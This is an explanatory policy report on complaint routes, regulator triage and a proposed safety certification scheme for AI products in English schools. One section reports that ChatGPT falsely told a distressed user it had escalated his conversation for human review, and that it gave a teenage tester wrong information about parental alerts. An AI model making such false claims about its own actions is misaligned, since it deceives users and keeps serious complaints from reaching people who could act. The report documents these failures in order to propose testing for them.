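| Both | 50 |

In this example, informing applicants does more good than repairing the helpline, although the city should do both. The same applies to an AI product in a school, where a complaints button is of limited use to parents who don't know that their child's school uses the product or that the feedback on an essay came from AI.

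A regulator can compensate for missing complaints by looking for breaches itself. The DCWP reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors later reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, though some may turn out not to be breaches. All 32 companies had published a bias audit, so the sample left out every employer that had ignored the duty to publish.

The department told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because it had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another, and it promised clearer instructions, staff training and better records. But it declined to research why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding breaches without complaints. Even without the resources to inspect every employer, the department could phone a few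 dozen job applicants and ask whether they knew about the law.

A group of schools could test a supplier in much the same way. The supplier's contract could allow a few unannounced test complaints each year, some sent through the button in the product and others by email. The schools would record how long the supplier took to reply and whether someone with the power to restrict the product had seen each complaint. If nine out of twelve tests went unanswered, the schools would know enough to demand changes, even though twelve tests are too few to give a precise success rate.

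### A complaint that the chatbot said it had passed on

Allan Brooks complained to OpenAI after nearly a month of conversations with ChatGPT in May 2025. ChatGPT had convinced him that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world was in his hands. The transcripts run to over a million words. Steven Adler, who had previously worked on safety at OpenAI, analysed them with Brooks's permission in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025).

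Once Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally" and that the company would take it seriously. Brooks asked whether this was true, and ChatGPT said it had also flagged the conversation manually. A few hours later, it said the conversation was marked for human review as a serious incident.

ChatGPT had invented all of this. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that the chatbot could not request a human review or see whether automatic systems had flagged a conversation. Such a false promise can be worse than a refusal, because someone who believes the company is already looking into their complaint has no reason to send it elsewhere. Brooks was sceptical enough to contact OpenAI's support team directly. Adler describes another distressed user who believed ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's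 executives.

Brooks told OpenAI's support team that he had suffered severe psychological harm and feared for other users, and offered to send the full transcripts. After an automated exchange, he received instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him. He replied that he was reporting psychological harm and asked for immediate escalation to the safety or legal team. He then received general information about chatbots making mistakes and a suggestion to give bad answers a thumbs-down. He sent more detail, including files of excerpts, but OpenAI again did not engage with it.

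Brooks had found a working address and received replies, so OpenAI had a complaints route of sorts. But at least in this case, nobody sorted complaints by severity, a step that should have brought his message to a safety specialist. Adler has some sympathy for OpenAI because it receives an enormous number of messages and many support staff are not equipped to help people in crisis. But support staff without clinical training could still follow a simple written rule to forward messages that mention severe psychological harm.

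This is strong evidence about what happened to Brooks, since it rests on the written exchanges and OpenAI confirmed the central point about ChatGPT's abilities. It can't show how often OpenAI mishandled such complaints. Measuring that would require a sample of serious complaints, including those that the company handled well and that nobody wrote about.

OpenAI has since added the parental controls and alerts, but these would not have helped Brooks, who is an adult and was trying to reach the company. ChatGPT has also given users wrong information about the alerts. In Common Sense Media's tests, it told a tester posing as a 16-year-old that it would not contact parents, although the account was linked to a parent and notifications were on. A teenager could reasonably feel betrayed if an alert then went to their parent.

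Suppliers can test for false promises before they release a product. They could ask their chatbot in a hundred different ways to report a conversation, and check whether it ever claims to have done something it can't do. Adler recommends giving the chatbot an up-to-date list of its features and regularly testing whether it describes them honestly. For complaints, a supplier could have the software show a fixed message with a link to the complaints form, instead of a model-written answer.

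### A decision not to call the police

In another case, concerns about a user did reach people at OpenAI who could act on them. In June 2025 the company banned the account of a person who later carried out a deadly shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported after the attack that an automated system had flagged the user's descriptions of gun violence, and that about a dozen employees had discussed what to do. Some wanted to tell the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it.

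OpenAI said the account had not met its threshold for a report to the police, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. It later told the Canadian government that it had changed its criteria and would now report such an account.

Unlike Brooks's complaint, this warning came from inside the company, and the company made a decision on it. The weak point was either the rule or how OpenAI applied it. The decision is easier to condemn in hindsight. The employees did not know what would happen, and many people who write about violence never commit any. A lower threshold would send the police to the homes of more people who pose no danger.

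OpenAI disclosed the rule, but to judge it, outsiders would also need to know how many accounts staff reviewed, how many they reported and, as far as anyone can tell, how often the reports were justified. A supplier of a classroom chatbot faces a similar choice about when to contact a safeguarding lead. Schools have good reason to want a lower threshold, because an unnecessary conversation with a teacher is usually much less serious than an unnecessary visit from the police.

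### When a regulator sorts the complaints

People who cannot resolve a personal data problem with a company can complain to the ICO. The ICO has more complaints than it can easily handle. It received 39,721 in 2023/24 and 42,315 in 2024/25, and it expected 45,000 to 55,000 in 2025/26, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Proposed Claim for Judicial Review* (2026), a letter threatening the ICO with legal action.

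In February 2026 the ICO introduced a new way of sorting complaints. Its *Data protection framework* says the ICO assesses each complaint individually but records some "for information purposes only", without further investigation. Staff first consider whether the problem has caused, or is likely to cause, a high level of harm. According to Baker McKenzie's *ICO updates data protection complaints framework*, they also consider whether it significantly affects vulnerable people such as children, how many people it affects and whether looking into it would improve data protection practice.

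The campaign groups Good Law Project and Open Rights Group announced their challenge to the ICO in June. Good Law Project's *We’re challenging the ICO for ignoring thousands of data complaints* (2026) says that the ICO received nearly 40,000 complaints in a year and issued only two fines. It argues that companies now have little to fear from breaking the law. Duncan McCann, Good Law Project's technology lead, accused the regulator of throwing complaints into "a digital bin".

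The ICO told the campaigners that its initial sorting of complaints legally counts as an investigation and that it alone decides how to use its resources. A spokesperson told Computer Weekly that complaints were at a record high and that the regulator had to focus on those with the greatest risk of harm (*UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints*).

The number of fines is a crude measure of what the ICO does with complaints, because the ICO can also get a company to correct a record, hand over data or change a practice. Its audits of education technology companies led to hundreds of recommendations. Still, a company that breaks the law knows that a fine is very unlikely. One respondent to the ICO's consultation cited research suggesting that people comply more because they expect enforcement than because they fear a severe penalty. The ICO disagreed that its approach would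 lead to widespread non-compliance, and argued that faster work on serious cases would give companies more reason to obey the law.

The campaigners also exaggerate slightly when they say that the ICO shelves all complaints about low or moderate harm. Under the framework, a complaint about moderate harm could still get attention if it involved a child or affected many people. The ICO has also said that at busy times it may have to put even some complaints about high harm in a queue.

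### Does sorting count as investigating?

The legal dispute is about how much the ICO has to do before it closes a complaint. The law requires it to investigate "to the extent appropriate" and to tell the complainant the outcome. In a 2023 case brought by a man named Delo, the Court of Appeal held that the regulator can stop once it has formed a view on how likely it is that a company broke the law, without deciding whether it did.

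Mishcon de Reya, acting for the head of the Open Rights Group, argues that the ICO can't form such a view if it only records a complaint at an early stage. This argument is strongest when staff set a complaint aside because the harm seems minor, since the amount of harm is weak evidence of whether the company broke the law. But an experienced officer can sometimes tell from a parent's documents alone that a breach is likely. Whether the system is lawful may therefore depend on how staff sort complaints, which outsiders can't see. The Good Law Project said it would watch how the ICO handled cases over the following months and sue if the regulator continued to ignore valid complaints.

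The ICO's examples suggest to schools and parents how it would treat problems with an AI product. It rates the harm as high when a school accidentally emails a child's medical details to all parents. It would probably give the same rating if a chatbot sent a pupil's disclosure of self-harm to every teacher. It rates the harm as low when an employer hands over someone's data two days late and leaves out a document that it later provides.

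The second example matters to parents who request a transcript as evidence for a safety complaint. If a supplier or school sends it late, the ICO may treat the delay as minor, but it accepts that a delay can cause moderate or high harm if it prevents someone from acting on important information in time. A parent should therefore explain in the complaint why they need the transcript and what could happen without it.

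### How many complaints trigger a review

The ICO updated the framework in July. *UK privacy regulator adopts risk-based triage for data protection complaints* (Boguslawski and Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the framework gives case officers more discretion to archive lower-risk complaints, although every complaint still receives an initial assessment. The ICO's *The overall approach* records that some consultation respondents had feared children would lose out. Complaints that significantly affect children are now among the ICO's stated priorities.

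The ICO will also review any organisation that attracts 12 complaints in a month, though this will not automatically lead to action, according to MLex's *Data complaints affecting children, large groups prioritized in new UK framework* (2026). In its consultation, the ICO had given six complaints in two months as an example threshold. The new threshold is four times that monthly rate.

A threshold is a sensible way to find a company that causes many small problems, but a fixed number is poor at catching small suppliers. If one affected family in ten complains to the ICO, a supplier would have to affect about 120 families in a month to reach 12 complaints. A company with millions of users could reach 12 complaints through a fault that affected a tiny fraction of them. The supplier of a maths tutor with 20,000 pupils might never reach 12, even if its product was much worse.

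Complaints about classroom products may also be spread across many schools, because parents often know only the school's name and the school is usually responsible for the data under data protection law. If twelve parents at twelve schools complained about the same chatbot, there would be only one complaint against each school. The ICO could spot the pattern by asking every complainant which product was involved and counting complaints by product as well as by organisation.

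Staff would still have to follow up whatever better counting revealed. In August the ICO warned of a growing backlog and said it had not received the resources to deal with "unprecedented" demand, according to Civil Service World's *ICO warns of growing backlog and insufficient funds* (2026). A parent with an urgent safety problem should go to the supplier and the school first, even if they also have a good case for the ICO.

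## Certification, and whether it should be compulsory

Few schools have time to send test complaints to every supplier or to write thousands of test conversations. Under a certification scheme, an independent assessor checks each product once and every school can use the result. On 10 November 2026 the Department for Education opened a consultation on such a scheme for England, *Introducing an EdTech and AI product safety certification scheme*. It closes on 4 February 2027.

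Kenney (2026), in *Ministers plan 'ed tech certification scheme'*, reports that a government-funded pilot found schools faced a "persistent challenge" in working out which products would meet their needs. Safety was another reason for certification. In Tes' *Danger of edtech ‘Wild West’ for schools, warns minister* (2026), the education minister Paul Waugh said that schools want to be certain the products they buy are safe, and that the government was working on a code of practice for these products.

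### Who would run the scheme and who would check the products

The department would run the scheme in-house, as Lucas reports, and assessors outside government would examine the products. Press reports are therefore right to call the scheme both government-run and independently assessed. Suppliers would pay the assessors, and the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) would check that the assessors were competent. The MOT test for cars works in much the same way. The government sets the test, a private garage carries it out and the driver pays.

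People use the word "accreditation" loosely, which adds to the confusion. Lucas writes that accreditation will focus on whether products meet safety requirements, and PUBLIC, a consultancy that studied such schemes for Ofcom in 2023, also used the word for checks on products. Under the proposal, UKAS would accredit the assessor and the assessor would certify the product. A supplier that advertised its chatbot as "UKAS-accredited" would be wrongly implying that UKAS had checked it.

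The scheme would cover four types of product. Lucas mentions filtering tools and management information systems, which hold pupils' records. Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026) also mentions AI tutoring tools and platforms for pupils with special educational needs. The invented maths tutor would therefore probably need a certificate.

Certification would be voluntary for suppliers at first, but the department would include an expectation about certified products in statutory guidance, which schools must normally follow. A supplier without a certificate would not be breaking the law, but it might lose most of its customers.

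The department expects to need at least 18 months to build the scheme. Even if work began on the day the consultation closed, the first certificates would not appear before August 2028. Until then, schools have to rely on suppliers' self-declarations and whatever checks they can make themselves.

### What an assessor would need to test

Tes quotes one proposed requirement, that suppliers design products to "minimise the risk of emotional or developmental harm to children". A supplier could hardly show that it had done this without a risk assessment, so the requirement implies one. But "minimise" is no more precise than the "clear" assessment in the existing standards, and it sets no limit on how many disclosures of self-harm a product may mishandle. The requirement also doesn't oblige suppliers to answer complaints or publish their safety decisions. Both duties need their own criteria, which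 an assessor could check from documents or by using the product.

| | Check on paper | Check in use |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | The supplier has a signed and dated document | The assessor repeats some of the supplier's tests and adds new ones that the supplier has not seen |
| Complaints | The supplier has a written procedure with a time limit | The assessor sends several unannounced complaints and records who replies, and when |
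| Disclosure | The supplier has published a policy | The assessor compares the last few releases with the policy |

Checking documents is cheaper than checking controls in use, so the people running a scheme will be tempted to check only documents if they are under pressure to keep fees low. The EDDS Institute, whose audits found policies without working controls, told MPs that assurance should move from reviewing documents to verifying that controls work in practice.

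Schools already have some experience of a narrower scheme, in which the UK Safer Internet Centre accredits filtering products for schools by assessing providers against set standards. Powell writes in *School Issued Devices Should Not Rely on Filtering Alone* that the scheme "is not a guarantee." It covers filtering but not monitoring, so a school could buy an accredited filter and still receive no alert about a pupil in distress. A certificate for an AI tutor should state plainly what the assessor did not test.

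The University of Oxford's collection of imagined products, which invites examples of compliance, clear failure and difficult edge cases, could help make assessors more consistent. Before the scheme opens, the department could give every assessor the same twenty edge cases. If half the assessors passed a chatbot that the other half failed, the criteria would need more work.

### Auditors whom the polluter paid

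The best evidence on paid assessors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some had to commission regular environmental audits, and each chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor who reported illegal pollution could expect to lose the customer.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in a randomised trial. The trial covered 473 plants over two years. About half stayed with the usual system. For the others, the researchers changed several things:

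- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (tiny particles of soot and dust). Repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the auditors' false readings fell just below the legal limit.

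Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Some auditors worked under both the old and new arrangements at once, and they were more truthful only under the new one. This suggests that the improvement came from the arrangement rather than from the auditors' honesty or skill. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The plants that had polluted most made the largest cuts.

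The researchers made many changes at once, so their trial can't show which mattered most. A scheme that copied only the random assignment might get much less of the benefit.

The Gujarat result is a reason to worry about incentives in certifying AI products, but the 7% and 59% figures do not carry over. British assessors would risk their accreditation and reputation, and may well invent test results less often. However, auditors in Gujarat also needed official approval, and they still reported falsely. UKAS can check that an assessor has qualified staff and rules against conflicts of interest, and can watch it at work, but it does not repeat every assessment.

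In one respect, it is easier for an assessor to be lenient about an AI product than about emissions from a chimney. The emissions have a legal limit, and a second team can measure the same chimney a few days later. But two honest assessors may disagree about whether an AI tutor's reply to an unhappy twelve-year-old was good enough. An assessor who wants to keep a customer can therefore settle every doubtful case in the supplier's favour without writing anything false. Numerical thresholds would make this harder.

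### Seals that attracted the wrong websites

A certificate can also mislead because of who applies for it. In *Adverse selection in online 'trust' certifications and search results* (2011), Edelman examined the privacy seals that websites display to reassure visitors. He compared lists of certified sites with safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested sites for problems such as spam and unwanted software.

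Among sites certified by TRUSTe, the best-known issuer of seals, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of other sites. Certified sites were still more likely to be untrustworthy when Edelman compared them only with other complex commercial sites. Sites with a rival seal, BBBOnline, which had stricter requirements, were slightly more trustworthy than average.

Economists call this *adverse selection*. A well-known shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it. A dubious shop gains a lot, and if the issuer doesn't check carefully, it can get the seal as easily as an honest one. Edelman's figures don't show that TRUSTe's seal made any site worse.

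TRUSTe mainly certified privacy practices, while SiteAdvisor looked for a wider range of bad behaviour, so some certified sites that SiteAdvisor flagged may have kept the promises TRUSTe had checked. The same mismatch could arise in schools. A parent who sees a safety badge on an AI maths tutor will probably assume that someone has tested how it responds to a distressed child, even if the assessor examined only documents.

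The invented figures below show how much the results of certification depend on the assessor's strictness. Suppose schools can choose among 1,000 products, of which 200 are unsafe. When certification is voluntary, suppliers seek it for 75% of the unsafe products and 25% of the safe ones. A lax assessor passes every product, while a strict one passes 95% of the safe products and 10% of the unsafe ones.

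| Scheme | Certified products | Share of certified products that are unsafe | Unsafe products still on sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, lax | 350 | 43% | 200 |
| Voluntary, strict | 205 | 7% | 200 |
| Compulsory, lax | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Compulsory, strict | 780 | 3% | 20 |

If the scheme is voluntary and the assessor is lax, a school would do better to avoid certified products, since only 8% of the uncertified ones are unsafe. Making the lax scheme compulsory would remove this perverse result, but every unsafe product would then carry a certificate. A strict scheme makes the certificate worth having whether it is voluntary or compulsory, but only a compulsory one takes most of the unsafe products off the market.

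The English scheme should suffer less from adverse selection than website seals did, because if schools are under pressure to buy certified products, good suppliers will need a certificate as much as bad ones. Lax assessment is then a bigger danger than the wrong suppliers applying, since schools will rely on the certificate when they choose products.

### Paying assessors without letting suppliers choose them

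Suppliers can pay for assessment without choosing the assessor. The department could collect a fixed fee from each supplier, randomly assign an assessor with the right expertise, and pay the assessor directly. It plans to run the scheme in-house, so it would be well placed to do this. Gujarat's pollution regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

The department could also have a second assessor re-examine a random sample of products. Suppose the first assessor wrongly passes ten products a year. If the second re-examines 10% of all products, there is a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) that the sample will include at least one of those ten. Re-examining 20% raises the chance to 89%. The second assessor might still miss the fault, but a first assessor who knew these odds would have good reason to be careful.

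A supplier that fails must not be able to quietly try other assessors until one passes it. A central record of applications would prevent this. The department should also publish each assessor's pass rate but interpret it carefully, because an assessor that happened to receive ten good products should pass all ten.

### Finding enough assessors

Certification doesn't work without people who are able to assess AI products. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists a shortage of skills among the obstacles to a good market in assurance, which means checking AI systems and reporting on whether they can be trusted. An assessor needs to understand machine learning, the law, ethics and testing, and few people understand all four. A team assessing classroom products also needs someone who understands children and safeguarding.

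Access to information was another obstacle. A company may refuse to show an outsider its data or model, and a small supplier may be unable to because it has no access to the model.

The government planned a framework of the skills assessors need and an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. It also compared ways of raising standards and favoured starting with professional certification, a qualification for individual assessors. The school scheme would instead rely on accrediting the organisations that assessors work for, and UKAS needs settled standards to check those organisations against. The department will have to produce those standards during its 18 months.

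The first round of assessments could take 90 full-time assessors a year. This assumes that 1,200 edtech businesses, the department's upper estimate for England, each have one product in scope and that each assessment takes 15 working days, for a total of 18,000 days. If only a third of the businesses had such a product, 30 assessors would be enough. Both the 15 days and the one product per business are guesses, but assessors who test products in use will need far more time than those who read documents. A rush of applications before a deadline would make the shortage of assessors worse and encourage hasty work.

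### Certifying a product that changes every month

An assessor certifies the product as it was on the day of the test. If the model behind a maths tutor changes every month and the certificate lasts a year, pupils will spend eleven of the twelve months using versions the assessor never saw. A full assessment after each change is not feasible, because many suppliers would replace the model again before the assessor had finished.

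The US Food and Drug Administration has faced a similar problem with medical devices that use AI. Its 2024 guidance lets a manufacturer agree in advance on the changes it may make and how it will test each one, and then make those changes without applying again. In a similar scheme for schools, the assessor could approve the tutor together with a plan for testing updates. The supplier would then need a new assessment only for a change outside the plan, such as letting the tutor talk to much younger children.

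The tests after each update can be much smaller than the first set. If the supplier ran 3,000 test conversations at the start, it could run 300 after each monthly update. If the failure rate has risen to 1 in 100, those 300 have a 95% chance of including at least one failure.

The monthly tests will also cause some false alarms. A tutor that still fails only once in 1,000 disclosures would fail at least one of the 300 tests in about three months out of twelve. A single failure should therefore lead to a full set of tests, not to the loss of the certificate. The work is manageable because software can run the conversations, although people will have to check at least some of the replies.

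A supplier that runs its own tests can also ignore bad results. The assessor should keep some test conversations secret and run them without warning through an ordinary school account. That would also catch changes the model developer made without telling the supplier. The certificate should state the version and the date, and a public register should show whether it is still valid.

TRUSTe, which certified websites, shows why somebody has to enforce checks after certification. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection regulator, alleged that the company had failed to carry out its promised annual review in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled the case. Those websites had kept its seal without being checked again. A missed annual review would matter even more for an AI product, which can change more in a year than a website does.

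### The case for a legal duty

Campaigners want the law to require safety standards. In February, 5Rights criticised the government for offering only to "consider consulting" on certification. It argues that children and teachers use this technology every day and that its spread has raised concerns about a lack of evidence. Children rarely choose their classroom software and can't easily refuse it, so the case for a legal duty is stronger than for an app people download for themselves.

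Compulsory certification also protects careful suppliers. A supplier that pays for an assessment and delays a release to fix a fault has higher costs than a rival that does neither. Under a voluntary scheme, the rival can offer a lower price, and a school with a tight budget may accept it. A legal duty would also make risk assessment, complaint handling and disclosure enforceable, since a supplier that left complaints about a product unanswered could lose the right to sell it.

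### The cost to small suppliers

Suppliers worry about cost. BESA, their trade association, arranged a meeting between its members and the department on how to make the scheme "effective, proportionate, and deliverable", according to BESA's *Member Roundtable with the DfE*. Proportionality matters because much of the cost of an assessment is the same for suppliers of any size. If an assessment cost a hypothetical £10,000, a supplier with 20,000 pupils would pay 50p per pupil, while one that served 500 deaf pupils would pay £20 per pupil and might decide to close.

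Research on data protection law gives some support to the fear that rules drive out small products. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied Google's app store before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation came into force. They found that about a third of the available apps left the store and that the number of new apps fell by half. Many apps have hardly any users, so the apps that left made up much less than a third of total use, and some of them may have handled data carelessly. But the fall in new apps is harder to dismiss, because nobody can tell which of the apps that were never released would have been good.

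Certification might affect classroom products less, since schools already expect suppliers to meet many requirements, or more, because an app developer could comply with data protection law without paying an assessor. The department could reduce the burden by charging small suppliers less, sharing a set of test conversations and setting fewer requirements for low-risk products. A tool that turns a teacher's notes into a worksheet does not need the same assessment as a tutor that talks to children in the evening.

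A certification scheme should not lower its safety threshold for small suppliers. An AI tutor that misses a pupil's disclosure is just as dangerous when it comes from a company with three staff. If a small specialist product is valuable and its maker can't afford the assessment, a public subsidy would be better than an exemption.

### What should trigger legislation

Ministers have chosen a voluntary scheme, which they may make compulsory if too few suppliers take part. This is sensible while assessors are scarce and nobody has tested the criteria. A badly drafted requirement is much easier to correct in a voluntary scheme than in an Act of Parliament. The threat of legislation should also bring in some suppliers who would otherwise wait.

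The threat of compulsory certification will work better if ministers say in advance what counts as low uptake and when they will measure it. Otherwise, suppliers may reasonably expect the decision to be delayed. Ministers should count pupils as well as products. If 90% of products had certificates but the most popular chatbot did not, most pupils might still be using an uncertified product. A school scheme would also not apply to the general-purpose chatbots that pupils use at home, which the government's separate consultation on the Online Safety Act may partly cover.

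Uptake is also the wrong measure of the certificates' quality. Suppliers would readily sign up with an assessor that passed everything, and ministers who looked only at the number of certificates would call the scheme a success. Before making certification compulsory, ministers should have second teams re-examine a random sample of certified products and publish what share should have failed. There is a good case for requiring every supplier to take part if that share is one in fifty, but if it is one in five, the department should fix the assessments first.
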